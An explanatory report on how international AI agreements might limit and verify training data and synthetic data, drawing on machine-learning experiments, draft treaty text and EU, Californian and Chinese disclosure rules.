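# Verifying Training Data and Synthetic Data Under AI Governance Agreements

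## Why would an AI agreement need rules about training data?

Training data is the text, code, images and other material an AI model learns from. Researchers who want states to agree on limits to AI development have written mostly about computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Fewer have examined whether an agreement should also limit data, and how compliance could be checked. No such agreement is in force. The proposals are drafts, and the evidence on whether they could work comes mainly from machine-learning experiments.

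### From web page to model

A language model predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means showing the model text and adjusting the weights to make its next prediction slightly better. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of one. All the data used to train a model is called its corpus, and the largest corpora contain trillions of tokens. They have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

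Most of this material comes from the web. Developers download pages in bulk, often from the public archive Common Crawl, and then discard much of it as duplicate, spam or uninformative. Filtering has changed a lot in a few years. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes OpenWebText, a 2019 corpus, as about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on scrapes of the whole internet, and its developers trained a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) to predict which pages would improve a language model.

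Many developers now also have an AI model rewrite the pages that survive. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture by a researcher at the chip company NVIDIA, gives an example. The original sentence says that California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power. The rewritten version keeps the state, the year and both figures but changes nearly everything else. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, distinguishes this rephrasing from generating text from scratch, as Microsoft did with the textbook-like material for its early Phi models. It lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report heavy use of rephrasing or real gains from it.

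Training itself starts with pre-training, a long stage in which the model learns language and general knowledge from the corpus. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Much of the data in this last stage is the model's own output, so it is hard to say where "the training data" ends. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training.

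Synthetic data is training data that an AI model generated, wholly or in part, such as the reworded California sentence. Improved data is data that someone selected, rewrote or generated so that a model learns more from the same amount of computation. It can be entirely human-written, like a page that UltraFineWeb's classifier selects. The two categories overlap, but some synthetic data is not improved, such as chatbot-written junk that a web scraper collected by accident. An inspector who has measured the amount of one therefore still has to measure the other.

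### What a limit on computation leaves open

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists computing power, algorithms, and the amount and quality of data as the three inputs to progress in frontier AI. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that if an agreement controls only computing power, progress continues through algorithms and data.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft so far. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, and would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23. The 10^23 limit would also apply to further training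 of any model that existed before the agreement. Developers would have to report runs above 10^22 and get approval before starting, and smaller runs would go unmonitored. DeepSeek-V3, which the draft's commentary places near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would have covered it. Sixteen H100s, the standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

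A threshold is set in operations, but the danger depends on what the finished model can do. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at the slowest rate, after four years a permitted run of 10^24 operations would produce a model that takes about 8 × 10^25 operations today, so the agreement would have to lower its thresholds to keep permitted capability at the same level. Better training data has a similar effect. A developer whose new corpus cuts the computation needed for a given capability to a fifth has, in effect, a cap five times as high.

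Scher and colleagues count data curation and data generation among the methods behind frontier models, and their proposed agreement would limit training runs above the monitoring threshold to methods from an approved list. The developer would also have to report all training data before the run and give inspectors supervised access to it. But the article on training has no rule about what the data may contain. Scher later sketched some possible rules, including limits on how much of the data AI may generate and which models may generate it. Whether such rules are worth the trouble depends on how much efficiency developers gain from better data.

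### How much better data is worth

The estimates disagree, partly because they measure different things. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much extra computation the models then needed. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they could account for a factor of about 3,360. Most of it came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and quantity of data. They ran no experiments on data quality. They took a figure of 3x or less from the literature, judged it highly uncertain and left it out of the total. Better data selection is one of several things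 that could explain the remaining gap of 6.5x, so the paper doesn't show whether data quality matters a lot or a little.

Patel and Han compared the effects of better training data and better model recipes in a small experiment. They took a representative public model recipe and a representative public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 operations, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, six years of improvements in corpora cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, while six years of improvements in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from the newest corpus without using the newest recipe.

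That result has limits. The draft agreement's ban begins at 100,000 times the largest of these compute budgets. The benchmarks are mostly English multiple-choice questions, which favor some corpora over others. The Pile, for example, a varied collection with a lot of code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han also suspect that data quality matters less for very large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. That caveat matters somewhat less under an agreement, because a cap on computation would hold developers to smaller models than they would otherwise build, and careful selection seems to help small models most.

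*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that better data has mattered far more than most of the algorithmic changes of recent years. Anson Ho largely accepts the argument in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, and that better data may explain most of the fall. He is unsure, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data and still found very fast progress. He puts most weight on synthetic data and on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, using 3% of the computation that had gone into training that model. The 3% excludes the larger model's own training,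 as would a computation threshold applied to each training run separately.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that software progress means getting the same capability from less computation and data. A rule that only limited the number of tokens would therefore miss much of that progress.

### Experiments with AI-rewritten text

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic data, which Patel and Han did not. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on corpora of up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to produce three kinds of synthetic data from unfiltered Common Crawl text: web pages rephrased in a cleaner, encyclopaedia-like style, web pages rephrased as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics seeded from the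 web. Then they varied the mixture. With one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text, models reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone at the larger data budgets. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse.

The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%, which is relevant to any proposal to cap that share. Using an 8-billion-parameter model to write the synthetic text worked better than using a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion model did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse, so a developer does not need a frontier model to make useful training data.

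*BeyondWeb* reports the accuracy of models with up to 8 billion parameters on 14 benchmarks. The baseline was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly curated web corpus. With DatologyAI's data, the same model reached that accuracy after 23.2 billion tokens, a 7.7-fold reduction. The paper also promotes DatologyAI's product, and the comparison favors that product because the company rephrased text it had already selected for quality, while RedPajama had undergone little selection. Compared with Nemotron-Synth, a strong synthetic corpus from NVIDIA, the reduction was 2.7-fold. This smaller figure is probably the better guide to what a skilled team gains over a competent rival, while the larger one is closer to the gap between a skilled team and one that does little with its data.

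The rewriting takes little computation. Tramel puts the RedPajama run at 8.64 × 10^21 operations and the equivalent run on DatologyAI's data at 1.48 × 10^21, including the generator's work. That is about 17% of the RedPajama figure, and a smaller generator would reduce it to 14%. Both runs fall below the draft agreement's monitoring threshold of 10^22, so developers could repeat them without reporting either. The draft also defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Generating synthetic text does not do that, so on a plain reading the generator's computation would not count towards any of the thresholds.

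### Does synthetic data limit itself?

If models got worse whenever they learned from other models' output, an agreement could leave synthetic data alone, since developers who overused it would only hurt themselves. The idea comes from a 2024 paper in *Nature* in which, as Tramel recounts, Shumailov and colleagues trained a chain of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare material vanished first, and the outputs grew more alike, an effect called model collapse. A phrase that turns up once in a million sentences may not appear at all in a finite sample of a model's output, so the next model never sees it and cannot reproduce it.

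In that set-up, each generation's output replaced the data before it, whereas developers keep the human text and add to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, also in 2024, that mixing in real data prevents the collapse. However, Kang and colleagues cite a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 1% synthetic data harmed a model of 124 million parameters trained on short stories.

Kang and colleagues' own, much larger experiments had mixed results. Rephrased text mixed with web text caused no degradation at the scales they tested. Textbook-style text often raised the error as the collapse papers predict, especially with small data budgets, but a corpus that was one-third textbook-style text still overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens. They tested only a single round of training, so the slow effect of many generations of models learning from a web full of earlier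 models' text remains unknown. The single round matters first for an agreement, because collapse does not seem to affect the mixture that speeds training most, and a state could use that mixture to gain an advantage.

### Four things to verify

If an agreement contains data rules, the party that trained the model (the prover) must show compliance, and another party (the verifier) checks it. Scher splits the verifier's job into two steps, first establishing which data trained the model and then judging whether that data complies. He thinks the methods for the first step need more research before anyone could use them. For the second, he suggests, for example, running detectors of AI-written text over the corpus. It helps to divide the job further, into four questions.

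1. What did the prover declare?
2. Did the declared data train the model?
3. Does the declared data meet the rules?
4. Did the prover leave anything out?

A verifier can answer one of these questions well and fail completely on another. An inspector might run a flawless detector over a corpus that was never used to train the model in question. A verifier might prove that the declared corpus went into the model and still miss a small but potent addition to that corpus. The fourth question is the broadest, because the omission could be a few files within a declared run or an entire run at a site the verifier doesn't know about. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem in verifying restrictions on AI research, and no examination of declared data, however thorough, can find one.

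## What limits on training data could an agreement set?

Inspectors need a rule to judge whether a corpus complies. A ban on improving data would not work, because every developer improves data by deleting spam and duplicates. Scher expects negotiators to have trouble defining which improvements to forbid. He suggests that they might avoid the problem by limiting how much of the data AI generates, which models generate it, and which subjects it covers. He lists these limits in one sentence without working out the details, so evidence on their drawbacks and gaps has to come from other sources.

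### A cap on the AI-generated share

A share cap would limit the AI-generated fraction of a corpus to, say, 10%. It is meant to slow the efficiency gains that come from synthetic text, especially rephrased web pages. It would also stop developers from using AI to make up for a shortage of human writing. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) cites estimates that developers could run out of suitable public data between 2026 and 2032, and treats that scarcity as a natural point of control.

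A numerical limit also has some diplomatic appeal. Scher and colleagues note that treaties often use numerical caps, which head off disputes about what vaguer wording means. One of their examples is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But to cap AI-generated data, negotiators would have to define "AI-generated" themselves, whereas the kiloton is an established unit of energy.

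The agreement would also have to specify how to count tokens. Developers often show a model their best data several times, so the synthetic share depends on whether an inspector counts a repeated token once or every time. Developers also change the data mixture partway through training. A cap on the average over a whole run would permit a short final stage of purely synthetic text. Capping each stage separately would prevent this, but it would also ban much of today's post-training.

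A cap on synthetic data could make honest developers discard much of their training data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model from the American company Arcee AI that trained on 17 trillion tokens. The developers had prepared a mix of 20 trillion tokens, of which more than 8 trillion, about 40%, were synthetic, mostly rephrased web pages. If synthetic data had been capped at 10% of the mix and the other 12 trillion tokens had stayed the same, the developers could have kept about 1.3 trillion synthetic tokens and would have had to drop five-sixths of the synthetic data.

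A looser cap might achieve very little. Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text was around 30%, so a cap at or above that level would still allow the most useful mixture. A cap that slowed developers down would have to be much lower, and it would also restrict harmless uses. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025) describe several in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*, including generating examples of attacks so that a model learns to withstand them, and filling gaps in real records, such as financial data that comes mostly from cities.

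### A list of approved generators

An agreement could limit the source of synthetic data rather than the amount, by allowing only the outputs of listed models. This rule is aimed at distillation, which gives a developer some of a powerful model's ability without repeating the computation used to train it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that regulators account for a reduction of up to about tenfold in the computation needed when a developer reuses an existing model in this way. With a tenfold reduction, a run at the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations could produce a model that would otherwise take 10^25.

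An inspector would need to know the exact version of the model that produced each synthetic item. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that developers usually add safety training after pre-training, so an early version of a model may generate dangerous material that the released version would refuse to produce. A list that gave only a product name would not distinguish between the two versions.

An approved-generator rule might place little burden on honest developers who rewrite web pages. Kang and colleagues got no benefit from using a 70-billion-parameter generator instead of an 8-billion-parameter one, so a list of modest models would serve most of these developers. The burden would be greater for a company that uses its own models at every step. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes using two earlier Qwen models to generate synthetic data, particularly in mathematics, code and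 general knowledge. Under the rule, Qwen2.5's developers would have needed permission to use their own previous models.

They also used Qwen2 models to classify material and balance the subjects in the corpus. This can improve a corpus without adding AI-written tokens, so neither a share cap nor a generator list would restrict it.

### Restricted domains and the 5% code rule

Limits on subject matter are meant to keep models from gaining particular abilities. An agreement might restrict data on designing biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. To prevent the development of models that could automate AI research, Scher suggests that an agreement might allow no more than 5% of training tokens to be code and require the finished model to score below some threshold on benchmarks of AI research ability.

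The two conditions partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The share of code only roughly predicts what a model will be able to do, so the benchmark measures its abilities directly. But a low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring out an ability the model has. Scher expects them to try hard, including by fine-tuning the model, but accepts that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities.

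He offers the 5% as an illustration and doesn't defend the figure. The Trinity mix included about 0.8 trillion tokens of synthetic code, which is 4% of the total before counting any human-written code, so a similar corpus would probably break the rule. But 5% of 17 trillion tokens is 850 billion, more than 90 times the size of the 2019 OpenWebText corpus, and a model trained on that much code might still program well. The allowance also grows with the corpus, so a developer who doubled the ordinary prose could double the code. A fixed limit on code tokens would avoid that, though it would be harsher on large models that do many other things.

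To apply either version, an inspector has to sort every item by subject. Some items belong to two subjects. A programming tutorial mixes prose and code, and a proof written for a computer proof checker such as Lean is both mathematics and code.

How much a limit would hurt honest developers depends on the subject it covers. A limit on code would make models worse at one of their most popular uses, and a limit on biology could hurt medical research. Sometimes a model has to be trained on the restricted material to counter it. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of racist text, which developers may want to filter out, although a model trained without any may be poor at recognising it.

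### Regulating methods instead

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues instead uses a whitelist of approved methods for training runs above the monitoring threshold. The agreement's technical body would maintain the list, which covers data curation and data generation, so nobody would have to decide what fraction of a corpus is synthetic. Any method not on the list is forbidden by default, which suits a field where new techniques appear every month.

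Before training, the developer would submit the training data, the training code and an estimate of the computation. Training could start only after American and Chinese inspectors on site had both approved the run in writing, and either could demand changes. The technical body could refuse a run if it did not get enough access to the data. It could agree in advance to small changes during training, ask for checkpoints, and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

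Under the draft, inspectors verify that the training code uses only techniques on the approved list. This check could miss unapproved ways of selecting or generating data, because developers usually do that work before training begins, with separate software, and the training code may not show how they did it. The technical body could request records of this work, but the draft does not include them in what developers must always submit.

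The definitions also leave unclear whether rephrasing web pages with a model is a regulated method. "Data generation" counts as a method, but prompting a finished model does not, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Rephrasing generates data by prompting a finished model, so a developer who improves the data by writing better instructions for that model could argue that no regulated method has changed.

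Article VIII of the draft restricts research as well as training, and it has two versions. The version in the paper covers improvements to training methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed. A web version of *Article VIII* covers any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that would raise capabilities or efficiency. If those methods include data curation, as they do in the paper's definitions, research on a slightly better spam filter could be restricted under the web version but not under the paper's. Under both versions, officials decide which restricted research is banned and which may continue under monitoring.

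### What counts as "AI-generated"?

A share cap and a generator list both need a definition of AI-generated text, and there are two natural candidates. A word-based definition counts text as AI-generated if a model chose the words, while a content-based definition counts it only if a model supplied the information. Many of the difficult cases are AI-generated under one definition but not the other.

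In machine translation, a model chooses every word, but a human author supplied the content. Similarly, a model that extracts text from scanned pages outputs every character, although it is only meant to copy them. Few negotiators would want to restrict either kind of text, because scanned books are human writing that developers could not otherwise use, and developers who build models for small languages often have little besides translations to train on. *Kakugo* (2026), a project that trains small models in such languages, shuffled translated text and newly generated text into a single dataset. A definition of synthetic data based on whether a model produced the words would cover the whole dataset, while one based on whether a model produced the content would cover only the newly generated text, which an inspector would need labels to identify.

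The content-based definition therefore looks better, except in how it treats rephrased text. A rephrased web page, like a translation, expresses human content in a model's words, so a rule that exempts translations for their human content would exempt rephrased text too. Yet rephrased text is the main reason for having a cap, because it is the synthetic data with the best evidence of speeding up training. *BeyondWeb* describes it as cheaper to produce and more varied than text generated from scratch. The most workable answer is probably a word-based definition with named exemptions for translation and text recognition, provided the tools do nothing else to the text. That condition would take some policing, since a general-purpose model asked to translate a page may also tidy it up.

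People use AI to different degrees when they write. One person drafts an essay and has a chatbot correct the grammar, while another has the chatbot draft it and changes a few sentences. Any line between these cases would be arbitrary, and the finished text often doesn't show how it was written. An agreement could avoid drawing this line by counting only text that the developer generated or commissioned. But the developer could then benefit from synthetic text that someone else had put on the web, without it counting toward the cap.

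Web pages of unknown origin raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Hausenloy and colleagues note that once a page has entered a scraped dataset, it is often hard to trace back to its source, and they discuss making scrapers record where they found each item. That would help, although a web address doesn't show who or what wrote the page. Negotiators would need to decide how to count unknown pages by default. Counting them as human-written would let a growing amount of synthetic text escape the cap, while counting them as AI-generated would deny honest developers most of the recent web. A compromise would be to treat pages archived before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, as human-written. Some machine translations would be wrongly counted as human-written, and developers would still need a rule for newer pages.

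The last case is the output a model produces during its own reinforcement learning. The model writes almost all the text used in this process, so a strict cap on post-training data would effectively ban reinforcement learning. Exempting the output entirely would leave a large loophole, because developers can save it and train other models on it. *Ring-Zero* (2026) did this with reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. It trained two existing models on 100,000 samples from its own reinforcement-trained model. They consistently outperformed the same models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, for which DeepSeek had used 800,000 samples. A sensible rule might exempt output that stays within the run that produced it, but count it once the developer uses it to train a different model.

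### A thousand examples

Even with a good definition, a percentage can miss the data that matters most. *s1* (2025) provides the clearest example. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues wanted the simplest way to make a language model reason well. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google Gemini model write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They then kept 1,000 questions that were well formatted, hard for two smaller models, and spread over many subjects, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on those examples.

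Before the fine-tuning, the model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. Afterwards it solved 15, and 17 when the researchers also made it think for longer before answering. Without the longer thinking, its score on a set of PhD-level science questions rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on sixteen H100 chips.

The thousand examples came to 4.7 million tokens, or about one for every four million tokens in Qwen2.5's 18-trillion-token pre-training corpus. A 5% cap on synthetic data across the whole corpus would have allowed 900 billion synthetic tokens, enough for more than 190,000 datasets of this size. If sixteen H100s need about a week to reach the draft agreement's monitoring threshold, the 26-minute run reached only about 1/400 of it, so neither the whitelist nor prior approval would apply.

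Thirty problems is a small test, and more data did still help. A DeepSeek model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on the same competition. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their model had already learned to reason from its huge pre-training corpus, and that fine-tuning only activated the ability. If so, limits on large corpora still matter, because fine-tuning on a small dataset depends on abilities gained in pre-training. But many capable open models are already available to fine-tune. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this kind of distillation among the reasons why many AI projects now depend less on large, centralised computing.

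Much of the model's performance came from careful selection of the examples. Trained on the selected thousand, it solved 15 of the 30 problems before any extra thinking time. When the researchers instead chose a thousand examples at random from their well-formatted questions, it solved only 11. Training on all 59,000 took more than 50 times as much computing time, and the model solved 16. The accuracy of the answers mattered less. Only 53.6% of those in the selected set were correct, so an inspector who judged the dataset by its accuracy would have thought it poor.

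A generator list would work better than a share cap here, at least in principle, because it applies to a single example as much as to a trillion tokens. The choice of generator also affects how well the trained model performs. A week later the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write new traces for the same thousand questions, and the score on the 2025 competition rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Traces from Claude 3.7 worked less well than R1's. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model learned more from its own traces than from those of the stronger R1, perhaps because R1's style was too different from its own. So a list that excluded the most powerful models would block one way to train a better reasoner, but developers could still use a model's own output if the list allowed it.

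### Rules for the data supply chain

All of these limits apply to the developer, but Hausenloy and colleagues look at the whole data supply chain, from the people who write web pages to the companies that sell datasets. Governing this chain is difficult because data costs almost nothing to copy and is easy to hide, whereas computing power needs chips and buildings. They recommend introducing five measures in three phases.

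In the first and cheapest phase, people who publish dangerous material would place a unique random string in it, called a canary token, and register the string with a regulator. Developers would have to search their data for registered strings and remove any document that contained one. In the second phase, developers above a certain size would report their pre-training and post-training datasets to a government auditor, including sources, composition and filtering methods. Data vendors would have to verify who their customers are and keep records of large sales, as banks do to prevent money laundering. If that proved insufficient, a third phase would require developers to filter harmful content by criteria that government agencies set, and to protect their datasets and data-generating software from theft as carefully as they protect model weights.

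These are proposals for national regulators, but an agreement could oblige each state to adopt them. Vendor records would be the most useful addition, because they give an inspector the seller's account of what a developer bought as well as the developer's own. These records would not reveal material that a developer scraped or copied for free.

They would also reveal little about synthetic data. Thakur and Hausenloy observe that the same people generate the data, process it and train on it, so the supply chain has no separate links to inspect. Qwen2.5 is an example, because its developer used its own earlier models to write and sort data for it. In the thousand-example experiment, by contrast, the researchers got their traces by sending requests to a model that Google runs, so Google could in principle have had a record of them. Checks on customers could extend to companies that sell access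 to their models. But a developer who runs its own generator has no supplier, so an inspector would have to rely on the developer's records or on the data itself.

| Rule | What an inspector would need to know |
|---|---|
| Share cap | Which tokens a model generated, under the agreed definition; the size of the corpus; how often and at what stage the developer used each part |
| Approved generators | The exact version of the model behind each synthetic item, however small the dataset |
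| Restricted domain, such as the 5% code rule | The subject of every item, including mixed ones; for Scher's added condition, the highest benchmark score anyone could get from the model |
| Technique whitelist with prior approval | How the developer selected and generated the data, including work done before training; how much computation the run will use |
| Canary tokens | Whether any registered string appears in the data, and whether the developer removed the documents that contained one |
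| Mandatory filtering | What the filter let through, and whether the developer trained on the filtered version |
| Dataset reporting | Whether the report covers everything that went into the model |
| Vendor checks | Who bought which data, and what the developer obtained without a vendor |

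## What do existing laws on training data require, and do they work?

No treaty requires developers to account for their training data, but the European Union, California and China all have laws that require it in some form. The European and Californian laws require developers to publish a description of the data. China's standards prescribe tests on samples of the data, which makes them the closest existing example of corpus inspection.

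### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. Developers fill in a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage from pre-training to post-training. They give the approximate size of the corpus, name the large public datasets, list the web domains that supplied the most scraped material, and describe any licensed, user or synthetic data. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to document older ones.

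Four fields deal with synthetic data:

1. whether the developer, or someone acting for it, created synthetic data to train the model
2. whether that data is text, images, audio, video or something else
3. which general-purpose models on the market generated it, with links to those models' own summaries where available
4. information about any other generators, including the developer's own unreleased models

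The developer must describe in general terms what the generators in the fourth field were trained on, if it knows and if copyright holders or others need the information to exercise their rights. The Commission wants to stop developers from using a generator to avoid disclosing a source.

None of these fields requires an exact amount, so the form can't be used to check compliance with a share cap. The European Commission states that developers need not disclose the exact mix of their data, and the size field for text offers only three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Trinity's 17 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5's 18 trillion would both fall in the top range, as would a corpus ten times larger.

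The synthetic-data fields also exclude the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", such as writing descriptions of images. A developer could argue that rephrasing a web page counts as cleaning, and so leave the most useful kind of synthetic text out of these fields. Synthetic datasets that anyone can download go in the section on public datasets, where a developer has to name a dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type in the corpus. A few thousand potent examples would usually be far below that threshold.

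OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a completed form for a leading model. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and says it used synthetic text, images, audio and video. It lists its generators as "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4", and says it also uses unnamed internal and third-party models where training data is scarce. GPT-5.6 comes in at least three versions (Luna, Terra and Sol), so an inspector could not tell from the name alone whether the generator was on an approved list. Nor can a reader tell from the summary whether synthetic data made up 1% of the corpus or 60%.

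### How good are the summaries?

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the EU form into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives a contact address. It scores each check as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and gives more weight to the important ones. It then combines the results into one score for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

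A January 2026 search for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI found none. It found four from smaller developers, and a similar-looking document for Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as a summary under the Act.

| Model and developer | Overall transparency | Transparency on synthetic and other data |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 100% |
| Bielik v3 11B, SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 100% |
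| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B, Hugging Face | 82.5% | 60% |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% | 8.9% |

These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form. Apertus and Bria reported using no synthetic data, and the method skips the follow-up questions after a "no". A developer who falsely answered "no" could also get 100%, because the assessors did not examine any training data. SmolLM lost marks partly because Hugging Face put the names of its synthetic data generators in the wrong field, which would matter little to an inspector.

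A later assessment from the team's research group at Trinity College Dublin, AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5*, shows the same problem. It scores OpenAI's answers on synthetic and other data at 92.7% for transparency, but the assessors note that the named generator may not be uniquely identifiable and that the list may not be exhaustive. Either fault would make the declaration useless for a rule on approved generators.

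### Enforcement since August 2026

Large developers published little about their training data until the EU could punish them. In December 2025 the think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released models under the new rules without a meaningful summary of the training data. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce the rules. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries, nearly ten times as many as in January. The count in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since reached 80, with 46 models apparently still lacking a summary. Some of the growth comes from new models, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines caused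 much of it.

It also reached developers outside Europe and America. In early August the researchers found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, but their list now includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

The quality has improved less. Small, open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative still get the best grades, while GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek-V4 has a D+ for both. The grading is strict because it also rewards information that the form makes optional, but some gaps are in required fields. As of August, AI Accountability Lab had found no developer that listed the specific websites it scraped, and most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version. Some developers write one summary for several models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini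 3 Pro family, so a reader can't tell which data went into which model.

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can request technical documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine for a missing or inadequate summary is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests went to companies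 that had published no summary and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office. These companies had to supply a summary and explain how they comply with copyright law.

These requests are for missing paperwork. The European Commission says that the Office will supervise the summaries without checking whether a developer used any specific content. The Office would also struggle to do much more at present, since its model evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

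### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers who offer generative AI to Californians must post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites, including its sources and owners, the number and types of data points, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. They must also state whether they used synthetic data generation in development. They may explain the synthetic data's purpose, but they are not required to, nor must they disclose how much they used or what generated it. This makes the law weaker than the EU form on every point that matters to an inspector. The statute sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general consumer protection law.

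Some developers seem to have put little effort into their disclosures. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues from the disclosure's style and formatting that a chatbot wrote all of it, and that Anthropic and its peers are not taking the law seriously. Chatbot authorship would be stronger evidence of low effort than of inaccuracy, since a chatbot can draft an accurate document.

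xAI went to court. In December 2025 it sued to block the law, arguing that disclosure would destroy the value of its trade secrets and that the state was unconstitutionally compelling it to speak. If a company will fight a domestic law that asks for a high-level summary, a state is unlikely to hand a rival the full details of its best developers' data without strong protection for secrets.

### China's sampling rules

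China's rules come from TC260, the committee that writes its national cybersecurity standards. In February 2024 it issued TC260-003, a set of basic safety requirements for companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public. The companies must assess themselves against these requirements, or hire someone to do so, and submit the results when they register a service with the authorities.

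The company first checks each source before collecting data from it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. After collection, it checks the material again with the same 5% limit. It must also keep evidence of where the data came from, such as licences for open datasets, records of its own scraping and contracts for purchased data.

The company then tests the corpus as a whole in two ways. Human reviewers read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must pass. Software, such as keyword filters and classifiers, checks a random sample of at least 10% of the corpus, of which at least 98% must pass. An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which include inciting subversion of the state, ethnic discrimination and breaches of trade secrets.

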